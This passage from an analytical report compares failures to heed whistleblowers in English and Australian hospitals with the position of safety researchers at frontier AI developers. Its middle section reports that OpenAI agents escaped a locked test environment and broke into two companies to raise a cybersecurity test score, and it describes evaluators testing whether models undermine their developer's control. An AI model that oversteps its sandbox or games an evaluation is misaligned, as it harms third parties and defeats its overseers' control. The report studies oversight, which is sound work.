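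Filtering largely explains why the non-executives at Bristol, Solihull and West Suffolk did not step in, but not why the executives, who had heard the original warnings, failed to act. Chester's board also knew by July 2016 that consultants suspected a nurse, but still backed the executives' plan. Ham recommends that non-executives visit the services they are responsible for and be accessible to staff. That would give them a second source of information, but they would still need the confidence to overrule a medical director.

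### Real uncertainty

The managers may not have known who was right. The Chester executives' lawyers argue this at length, describing a busy hospital with 600 beds and some 4,400 staff, and a suspicion that the consultants could explain only as a "gut feeling" about a nurse who had been on duty when babies died. Even the number of deaths was hard to establish. Brearey, the ward manager and another colleague each counted the deaths on the unit between 2010 and 2014, and their totals sometimes differed. The lawyers also quote Jeremy Hunt, the former Health Secretary, who said that a typical district hospital probably has a dozen deaths a month and that staff may come to see deaths as normal.

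The managers' duties conflicted too. Medland spoke of "not always aligned duties of care" to patients, staff and the hospital. As the lawyers understood his evidence, Francis said it is hard to be open with families while protecting a possible criminal investigation.

These difficulties were real, and an account of the case that omits them is unfair to the managers. But uncertainty is a reason to find out more, and managers elsewhere did not take easy opportunities to do so. Roylance refused to read the anaesthetists' letter, and Wake did not ask for an audit that already existed. At West Suffolk there was less uncertainty, because the anaesthetist had admitted the injection.

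The Chester executives looked for information but required too much of it before acting. They wanted the concern to be clear and other explanations eliminated before they called the police. In Thirlwall's words, quoted by Pilling and colleagues, safeguarding action "does not require colleagues to be sure of guilt".

### No-blame culture and suspicion of a person

Lowden reports that Thirlwall criticised a "no blame" culture. This explanation fits Chester best, because a manager who looks for faults in staffing, equipment and procedures will find some in almost any hospital. The Royal College's reviewers found real staff shortages at Chester, and the executives treated such findings as an answer to the consultants, even though an understaffed unit can also employ a dangerous nurse. *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare* similarly warns that reporting systems designed for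 routine concerns may not be enough for intentional wrongdoing.

No-blame culture is less convincing as a general cause. The deaths at Bristol happened before the NHS adopted the policy in earnest, and Solihull's managers opened a case against an individual. At West Suffolk, the executives were lenient with the anaesthetist, whom they were inclined to trust, but they even used fingerprinting to find out who had written to a widower. Whether managers look for faults in the system or for a culprit may depend on whether they like the person under suspicion.

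### Bundaberg: the same failure outside the NHS

Queensland Health, the Australian state's health department, ran the public hospital in the coastal city of Bundaberg. In 2003 the hospital hired a surgeon, Jayant Patel, without discovering that regulators in Oregon had restricted his practice. Toni Hoffman, the nurse in charge of intensive care, saw what happened to his patients after surgery. She complained repeatedly to the hospital's managers, partly because he was attempting major operations that a small hospital was not equipped for.

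Several of the English explanations apply to Patel's case. Managers treated Hoffman's complaints partly as a personality clash. She was also a nurse criticising a surgeon. Patel did a lot of planned surgery, which helped the hospital meet targets linked to its funding.

In early 2005 Queensland's chief health officer, Gerry FitzGerald, came to review the surgery. According to the Queensland Public Hospitals Commission of Inquiry, he had reached no firm view on Patel's competence when he left. But Patel and Darren Keating, who ran the hospital's medical services, had promised him that Patel would stop performing complicated operations there. FitzGerald expected to finish his report in four to six weeks, but it took longer because he needed figures on what was normal in comparable surgical practices.

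FitzGerald was right to limit the surgery before deciding whether the surgeon was competent. But the limits were weak because, like Paterson's agreement at Solihull, they relied on the surgeon and his managers to keep them. The delay over comparative figures also resembles the argument at Bristol, where people who doubted the data did little to get better data.

Without waiting for the report, Hoffman went in March 2005 to Rob Messenger, a member of the state parliament, who made her complaints public there. Patel left Australia at the start of April. Later that month a newspaper reporter found his American disciplinary record with an internet search. The Queensland Public Hospitals Commission of Inquiry concluded that without the efforts of three people, the complaints might never have become public or received a proper response. It called Hoffman "the first and most important" of them.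 Douglas, the senior barrister assisting the commission, writes in *Queensland public hospitals Commission of Inquiry* that the commission's report, delivered that November, catalogued failures up to cabinet level.

Bundaberg was also a public hospital short of money, so it cannot show whether private or richer hospitals do better. But it makes any explanation based only on NHS trusts, boards or policy seem incomplete. Messenger had no special knowledge of surgery, but he could make it politically damaging for Queensland Health to leave the complaints unanswered.

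### When a warning is probably wrong

None of the six explanations fits every case well, and most of the hospitals had several of these problems at once. Loyalty, money, bad temper and thin evidence can all make a manager less inclined to believe a warning, which leaves patients exposed if they are protected only once the manager is convinced. Under the protocol in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations*, protection does not depend on whether the manager believes the warning. An invented example shows why it can be right to act on a warning that one thinks is false.

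Suppose that 2 per cent of surgical departments have a surgeon who is seriously harming patients. Colleagues raise the alarm in 60 per cent of those departments. They also raise it in 3 per cent of the safe ones, because they are mistaken or bear a grudge. A warning is therefore 20 times as likely in a department where the harm is real as in a safe one.

The 20 dangerous departments produce 12 warnings, and the 980 safe ones produce about 29. A medical director who receives one of these 41 warnings should give it a 29 per cent chance of being right. The chance is this low because, although a dangerous department is 20 times as likely as a safe one to produce a warning, there are 49 safe departments for every dangerous one.

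About seven in ten of the warnings are false, so a medical director who acts only on warnings that are more likely true than not would ignore all 41, including the 12 about dangerous surgeons.

Now suppose the medical director can stop the surgeon from operating for two weeks while an outside specialist reads the notes. By the rule already applied to the nurse at Chester, with *p* as the chance that the warning is right, the harm avoided (*H*) must exceed the cost of a needless restriction (*C*) by a factor of at least

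*H* / *C* = (1 − *p*) / *p* = 49/20, or about 2.5.

A fortnight without operating is unpleasant for an innocent surgeon and inconvenient for patients whose operations have to wait. Most people would think a serious avoidable injury is more than 2.5 times as bad. If the fortnight is just as bad for the hospital when the warning is true, because somebody has to cover the operations, the factor rises to 1/*p*, or about 3.5.

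| Prior chance of serious harm | How much likelier the warning is if the harm is real | Chance that the warning is right | Harm avoided must exceed cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 times | 29% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 5 times | 9% | 9.8 |
| 0.1% | 20 times | 2% | 50 |
| 10% | 20 times | 69% | 0.45 |
| 2% | 400 times | 89% | 0.12 |

The result is sensitive to both the prior probability of harm and how much more likely a warning is when the harm is real. In a hospital full of feuds, where safe departments also produce many complaints, a warning might be only five times as likely when the harm is real as when it is not, which weakens the case for protection. A very rare kind of harm, such as murder by a nurse, has a much lower prior probability, but protection can still be right because a death is so much worse than a temporary move.

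The last row of the table covers two colleagues who reach the same view independently. Each warning is 20 times more likely if the harm is real than if it is not. If the second colleague only heard about the harm from the first, the second warning adds almost no evidence. A manager should therefore ask each colleague separately what they saw and when they began to worry.

The model can also show how fear makes a lack of warnings less informative. If staff raise the alarm in 60 per cent of dangerous departments, the chance of serious harm in a department with no warning falls from 2 per cent to 0.8 per cent. If frightened staff raise the alarm in only 10 per cent of them, the chance falls only to 1.9 per cent, so a lack of complaints should give a manager almost no reassurance.

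No medical director knows these numbers, and people who like the surgeon will guess low. But even rough estimates show that a manager who waits to be convinced often waits too long.

### Lucia de Berk

Acting on weak suspicion is dangerous if people later forget how weak it was. Lucia de Berk was a nurse at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. In September 2001 an internal investigation led the hospital to file a complaint with prosecutors, according to a statement by its successor, Haga-Hospital (2010). The hospital promptly took a step that Chester's executives put off for ten months.

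A court sentenced de Berk to life in prison in 2003 for four murders and three attempted murders, and the next year an appeal court raised the total to seven murders and three attempts. According to DutchNews' *Wrongly convicted Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk dies, aged 63* (2025), the case relied heavily on statistics and on a claim that she had poisoned a baby. That claim, which toxicologists later disputed, led prosecutors to argue that she had killed other patients too.

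The statistical evidence became famous for an expert's calculation that a nurse had a one in 342 million chance of being present at so many incidents by coincidence. The *Petition for a retrial of the Lucia de Berk case* points out that one elementary error, unnoticed at the original trial, made the coincidence look about a thousand times less likely than it should have.

Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) pointed out in *Elementary Statistics on Trial* that the expert's model also left out differences between nurses in how many incidents they experience during their shifts. One nurse may care for sicker patients than another, or be quicker to call a doctor. Allowing for this variation makes an extreme total much more likely.

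Suppose nurses experience an average of two incidents a year. If every nurse has the same underlying rate, the chance that a particular nurse will experience eight or more in a year is about 1 in 900 (using the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events). If the rates vary widely around the same average, following an exponential distribution, the chance is (2/3)⁸, or about 1 in 26, and a large hospital would have several such nurses every year. DutchReview's *Lucia de Berk* gives a corrected chance of 1 in 25 for de Berk's case.

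Even if the figure of one in 342 million had been correct, it would have been the probability of the coincidence if de Berk was innocent, not the probability that she was innocent. Similarly, in the example of the surgical departments, only 3 per cent of safe departments produce a warning, yet 71 per cent of warnings come from safe departments.

The Dutch Supreme Court had upheld her conviction, but it ordered a retrial in October 2008, after she had spent more than six years in prison. DutchNews' *New trial for nurse Lucia de B (update)* (2008) reports that she had been free since April 2008 because of serious doubts about her guilt. The appeals court in Arnhem acquitted her on 14 April 2010, finding no evidence of a crime in any of the ten cases, according to RNZ's *Dutch nurse acquitted of killings* (2010). Red Deer Advocate's *Court acquits nurse of killing patients* reports that the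 prosecutors themselves had asked for an acquittal and that the attorney general apologised to her in person.

### Protection without a verdict

De Berk's case clearly shows the danger of treating suspicion as proof. But it is a weak argument against temporarily taking a nurse off the ward while somebody checks, because the severe harm came from her years in prison.

The formula for protection gives a much higher threshold when applied to punishment. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as failing to convict a guilty one, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 91 per cent. A 29 per cent chance could justify moving someone to other duties for two weeks, but it is far too low to justify a conviction.

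The two decisions are harder to keep apart in practice. Colleagues notice when a nurse is taken off the rota, and some will assume that managers have found evidence of wrongdoing. They may then remember ordinary events as sinister, or become suspicious of deaths that nobody had questioned before. Haga Hospital emphasised in its statement that the prosecutors had relied on their own research. But prosecutors who begin with a suspect and a hospital's list of incidents can easily repeat the hospital's mistakes.

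A trust can reduce this risk by how it carries out the move. Managers should write down what prompted the suspicion on the day they act, so that later discoveries cannot make the original grounds look stronger than they were. They should tell the person the real reason, unless the police ask them not to, and keep them on full pay. Outside reviewers should examine every comparable incident, including those that happened when the suspect was off duty, without knowing which those were. The trust should also set an early date to review the move, and someone other than the accusers should decide whether it continues.

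A court may never find a surgeon guilty, even when restricting his work was right. In 2010 a jury convicted Patel of manslaughter over three deaths, but Australia's High Court quashed the convictions two years later. He eventually pleaded guilty only to fraud, for hiding his record to get registered and hired. FitzGerald could not have known in early 2005 whether Patel was a criminal, but he did not need to know that to stop Patel from performing complicated operations.

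## What the hospital record suggests for safety staff at AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, employ researchers to find out whether those models are dangerous. Like the consultants at Chester, these researchers can warn executives, but the executives decide what to do. Since 2024 several researchers have said that their employers ignored or punished them, and the employers have mostly denied it. No public inquiry has questioned both sides, so outsiders must rely on press statements, leaked documents and social media posts.

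### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring without signing, said he had expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and carried his signature. OpenAI soon released most former staff from the promise.

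In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to encourage open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblowing law did not help them much because it concentrates on illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. The British Act is wider, because a danger to health or safety can qualify even if nobody has broken the law. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

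### Dismissals over confidential information

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, in April 2024. In a podcast interview two months later, he said he had received a formal warning for sending board members a memo he had written criticising the company's defences against foreign spies, which he shared with them after a security incident. He said the company later dismissed him for showing three outside researchers a document about safety planning, although he had removed the sensitive parts. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

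A similar dispute began in 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a locked test environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents reached the internet and broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training. The company also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

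About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak said he was told, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it.

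In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press and said that colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models closely. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to do this and that, according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

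OpenAI has not disclosed what the violations were, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished misconduct or dissent. The hospital cases give reasons to doubt both sides. Managers at West Suffolk and Birmingham sincerely believed charges that turned out to be unfair, but Francis also heard of staff who raised concerns to avoid action over their own performance.

Even if the researchers are right that OpenAI retaliated against them, that would not mean it ignored the danger. After the break-in, it paused training and called in an outside investigator, a step the executives at Chester took ten months to take. The dismissals could still make the next danger harder to detect, because its staff have seen what happened to the person who dealt with the investigator.

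### Resignations and open letters

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. Senior executives also signed it (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories by early August, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

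*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a statement from OpenAI supporting the idea in the employees' letter. The letter is therefore weak evidence that staff can safely oppose their managers. It is more like a letter about staffing levels that a hospital's doctors and its chief executive both sign and send to the Department of Health.

Jacob Coxon was more openly at odds with his employer. He worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts warning readers not to underestimate the technology. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits him with uniting three senators from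 opposite sides of the AI debate behind one bill. New York City Council invited him to testify in October at a hearing that also involved representatives of the companies (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)).

Coxon found an audience faster than any English doctor in the earlier cases. Wisheart said he first learned of Bolsin's audit figures more than two years after Bolsin began compiling them. But Coxon was warning that AI could become too powerful to control, and legislators cannot check that the way a hospital can check whether a woman has had a complete mastectomy.

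Other staff letters concern what companies should do with their technology. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to do so (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

### California's SB 53

The strongest American protection is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which California's governor signed in September 2025. According to CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), it took effect on 1 January 2026 and forbids employers to take adverse action against staff who make the disclosures it protects.

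The Act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. The list has probably grown since, because companies keep training models with more computing power.

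The Act's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. According to San Francisco Public Press, an expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. A pre-training researcher such as Coxon might not qualify, and a contractor who tests models would not. At Solihull, an equivalent rule could have protected a patient safety manager but not the oncologists who saw the women after surgery.

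The worker must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) gives the threshold for catastrophe as danger to 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, so the 30 to 35 excess deaths at Bristol, spread over five years, would have fallen well short. The breach provision is more useful for everyday problems. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, so an employee who sees the company skip a promised test has something specific to report.

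Protected workers can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate (Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025)). The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. Employers must remind staff of their rights every year. They also cannot use a contract to prevent a protected disclosure, which partly addresses the problem of exit agreements.

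Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. According to a summary by Plural, an employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger or the breach to use it. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, and report disclosures to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an allegation concerns an officer or director, the company does not send that person the report.

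These duties go further than anything an English trust owes a nurse. In 2018 West Suffolk's chair forwarded Dr C's complaint to the chief executive, who then called her to a meeting about her own behaviour. But the company has no deadline for reaching a decision, so it could report every month for a year that it is still looking into the matter.

A worker who sues over retaliation under California's AI law has an easier task than a dismissed doctor in England. She must show that her disclosure contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) does praise the law for giving staff a secure reporting channel and telling them their rights.

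### European and federal rules

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act by providers of general-purpose models. People who use it can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with the office. The Commission said that from 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblowing directive would protect people who report such breaches.

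The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. An organisation with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days. It then has three months to tell the person what it has done or plans to do, and why. This is close to the duty that Protect wants in Britain. But the directive applies only to breaches of EU law, and many of the most capable models come from companies whose researchers mainly work in the United States.

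The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and MeriTalk reported plans for a companion House bill. The bill would protect workers who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and could win back their jobs and double their lost pay (Legisletter's *S. 1792*). As of June 2026, the bill had not advanced since it was sent to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. Grassley argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements still discourage AI staff from reporting concerns, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

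### The companies' own policies

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over exit agreements. The policy confirms that staff may report possible breaches of the law to regulators, and it prohibits retaliation. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it assessed to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 promised staff an anonymous way to report departures from the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

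Such promises are worth having, but West Suffolk had a good policy too. A policy is tested when an executive thinks the person using it is being disloyal or has mishandled confidential information. OpenAI's policy had been public for almost two years when the company dismissed the three researchers, and the argument since then has been about whether they were whistleblowers.

### Embedded evaluators

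In autumn 2026 two developers began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Its six members have company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The company cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026)), but it can require redactions.

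METR's first major report under these conditions, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable if faster progress is part of the danger, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

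OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later a test of its monitors | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
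| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six-week pilot |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but also thinks the arrangement falls short of the promise.

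Under the Apollo Research terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the project.

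With the right to explain such limits, the Royal College's reviewers at Chester could have said publicly that their terms left out the consultants' main question. However, hospital reviewers were often most useful when they talked with staff, and the rule about these conversations limits what evaluators can do. If a researcher tells Apollo Research that managers dropped an important test, Apollo may have no other way to confirm it.

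### How AI developers differ from hospitals

| | English hospitals | Frontier developers | Effect on dissent at developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Deaths and injuries that staff can count | Mostly forecasts, with a few incidents | Weaker |
| Professional licence | Doctors and nurses must raise concerns, and can lose their licence | None | Weaker duty, but one threat fewer |
| Inspection | The CQC can inspect and close services | Mostly evaluators whom the company invites | Weaker |
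| Secrecy | Patients' privacy | Trade secrets and security | Weaker |
| Shares | None | Often a large part of an employee's wealth | Weaker before staff can sell, perhaps stronger afterwards |
| Other employers | The NHS dominates many fields | Few frontier developers, but many other technology employers | Stronger |
| Speed | Problems can persist for years | New models within months | Weaker |
| Public attention | Usually slow to arrive | Sometimes immediate | Stronger |

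The lack of countable harm is probably the greatest weakness. Bristol's surgeons performed enough operations for a running tally to reveal a problem, but nobody can tally catastrophes that have not happened. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent a year and an executive puts it at 0.5 per cent. After five years without a catastrophe, someone who initially thought both views equally likely should still give the researcher's view a 44 per cent chance of being right. Those years hardly settle the argument, although the executive will probably feel vindicated.

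Near misses are more informative. Suppose the researcher expects ten escapes from test environments a year and the executive expects two. If there are eight, that result is about 130 times as likely under the researcher's estimate as under the executive's (using the Poisson distribution). This would show that the researcher has a more accurate picture of the systems, though not that an escape will ever kill anyone. A developer that records near misses can therefore use current evidence to test part of a disagreement about future risk.

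AI researchers have no licensing body, which has mixed effects. Oliver said doctors and nurses "must" report dangers, but no regulator requires this of an AI researcher, so she cannot tell her manager that staying silent would put her career at risk. But nobody can threaten to refer her to the GMC either. Birmingham's 26 referrals and the 200 allegations against Mattu show how much damage a referral can do even when the regulator finds nothing wrong.

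Secrecy is a much bigger obstacle at AI developers than it was in hospitals. Bolsin showed his figures to at least half a dozen senior doctors, some of them at other institutions, and nobody dismissed him for it. Researchers at a frontier developer who ask outside experts for a second opinion risk losing their jobs, as Aschenbrenner says happened to him. The companies have a stronger case for secrecy than a hospital does, since a leaked training method could help a competitor or a hostile government. This makes it hard to tell whether a company is keeping information secret because it is dangerous or to protect itself.

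Shares give employees a reason to keep quiet, because a public warning could reduce the value of their own and their colleagues' holdings. Many OpenAI and Anthropic staff have become extremely rich on paper, and Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described some as "soon-to-be billionaires". Once they can sell their shares, they no longer need the salary and can afford a lawyer, unlike most NHS whistleblowers. Contractors and recent recruits have much less freedom to speak out.

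AI researchers can also leave more easily than doctors can. A heart surgeon who falls out with one NHS trust may struggle to find another post, whereas an AI researcher can join another technology company, a university or an organisation such as METR. Coxon had already worked for two frontier developers. Being able to leave helps the researcher more than it helps the company's safety, because a researcher who resigns can no longer see what is happening inside. Chester's paediatricians could keep pressing for a police investigation partly because they stayed.

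Slow remedies are less useful when AI advances quickly. METR estimates that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). At twice the pace, AI would advance as much in the three months the EU directive allows for a reply as it previously did in six. Day's first claim took four years to reach a hearing on how the trust had treated him. By the time a researcher won a similar case, the company would have long since replaced the model in dispute.

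Overall, these differences make internal dissent weaker at a frontier developer than in a hospital, but taking a warning outside easier. The developers' staff have more money and more job offers, and the public is more attentive to them, but the people who have to judge the warning usually lack the facts.

### Inference: a deadline for a reasoned answer

The hospital cases suggest that a named executive at each developer should have to answer every safety concern in writing, with reasons, within a fixed period such as two weeks. This is an inference, since no developer has publicly tested such a rule.

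Requiring managers to reply to warnings would work best against those who avoid the question. Roylance would have had to read the anaesthetists' letter to reply to it, and Solihull's managers would have had to find out whether anyone had done the audit. The requirement would do less against executives who are confident and wrong. Chester's managers could have written a plausible answer in July 2016, with a list of the reviews they had commissioned.

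Even in such a case, a written answer would show which facts the executive relied on, so that a director or an evaluator could check them. In California, the obvious place for it is the quarterly report to directors that SB 53 already requires. A deadline could also lead the executive to dismiss difficult concerns too quickly, so the executive should be able to answer that the matter needs more work, as long as they give a date and say what the company will do in the meantime.

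### Inference: precautions before proof

Under Thirlwall's protocol, managers are to act on a suspicion of deliberate harm without first deciding whether they believe it. A developer could adopt a similar rule for warnings about its models. The rule would be easier to defend there than in a hospital in one respect, because pausing a model does not stigmatise an innocent nurse or surgeon.

Acting on a safety warning is difficult because it can be expensive. Suppose a safety researcher warns that a model in training may be able to escape the company's control. A two-week pause would cost $200 million whether or not the warning is right, and would prevent the harm if the warning is right. If the harm would be $1 billion, the lower limit in California's definition, the pause is worthwhile when the chance that the warning is right exceeds 20 per cent. If the harm would be $100 billion, the threshold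 is 0.2 per cent. The executives and the researcher can therefore accept this reasoning and still disagree about the pause, because they estimate the harm differently.

Cheaper precautions avoid much of this argument. Cutting off the model's internet access for two weeks might cost $2 million, which lowers the threshold to 0.2 per cent even for the smaller harm. This resembles taking a surgeon off one type of operation while someone reviews the case notes. Managers at Solihull and Bundaberg relied on the surgeon to observe the limits, without an independent check, so someone outside the team building the model should check that the restriction is in place.

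The company also pays for the precaution, while most of the harm would fall on other people. If it would bear only a tenth of the $1 billion, it would never choose to pause, because it would be spending $200 million to avoid a loss of at most $100 million. Hospital managers had a milder version of this incentive when they worried about Paterson suing. This is a reason to have a regulator decide when precautions are required, or to have the company accept a rule in advance.

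OpenAI's pause after the break-in at Hugging Face shows that a frontier developer can stop training at short notice. But OpenAI stopped after its agents had broken into other companies, when something had clearly gone wrong. A rule about precautions would matter in the weeks before such an incident, when one or two researchers are worried and the launch date is close.

### Inference: a recipient the company does not employ

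An NHS guardian can only pass a concern on, whereas Scotland's independent whistleblowing officer can judge whether it was right. This suggests that safety staff at AI developers should be able to take concerns to someone outside the company who can examine the evidence.

Embedded evaluators have some of the qualities needed to receive staff concerns. They have technical knowledge that a public official may lack, they are already inside the company, and they do not report to the chief executive. But they were invited to assess models, and nobody has asked them to take staff concerns. SB 53 does not list them among protected recipients, so an employee who speaks to them may have to rely on the company's own view of what was confidential. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over conversations with an evaluator that it had asked him to deal with.

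The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR the following month, although it gave METR narrower access than Altman had promised. The arrangement still depends heavily on the company's goodwill, because a developer can decline to renew a four-month pilot, whereas an English trust cannot opt out of regulation by the CQC.

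A stronger version would treat conversations with an approved evaluator as protected disclosures, let the evaluator raise a concern directly with the board, and send unresolved concerns to a public authority. The security risk is that each extra person who knows a secret might leak it. Vetting and a secure room in the company's offices reduce that risk, and the developers already let evaluators see some of their most sensitive material. The evaluator's independence also needs protection. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, but not every evaluator would refuse such an offer.

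### Inference: consequences for retaliation

Unlike the trusts that paid Mattu and Gilby, a frontier developer that lost a retaliation case would be spending its own money. But compensation on the scale of Gilby's £1.4 million may help the researcher without deterring the developer, because it would hardly affect a company that can consider a $5 billion acquisition.

Personal penalties for executives would be a stronger deterrent to deliberate reprisals. But for managers who honestly think they are dealing with a leak or a troublemaker, as at West Suffolk, the record suggests a check before the dismissal. A developer that wants to dismiss someone who has recently raised a safety concern could be required to put its reasons in writing and show the evidence to a reviewer whom the executives did not choose. While the reviewer decides, the developer could immediately suspend the person's access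 to sensitive systems but keep them on full pay.

An outside review would have been useful in the OpenAI case whichever side is right. If the three researchers mishandled secrets, a reviewer could have confirmed it without publishing the secrets, and their colleagues would have less reason to be afraid. If they did not, the reviewer could have prevented the dismissals. The choice of reviewer is crucial, though. West Suffolk also hired an outside investigator, but asked the investigator only whether the executives had reasonable grounds for their complaints about Dr C.

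### Disagreements about judgement and strategy

Most dissent at AI companies is not about harm anyone has observed, which is a serious objection to all these comparisons. The doctors at Solihull could examine a woman and find breast tissue that Paterson claimed to have removed, whereas Coxon was predicting what future systems might do, and the employees who wrote about military contracts disagreed with a policy. Executives who have heard such an argument and rejected it have not ignored a warning in the way Roylance did. Their job is to make these decisions, and a company could not function if every rejected argument led to an investigation or a pause. Protecting such dissent too strongly might also give employees with unusual views a veto over everyone else.

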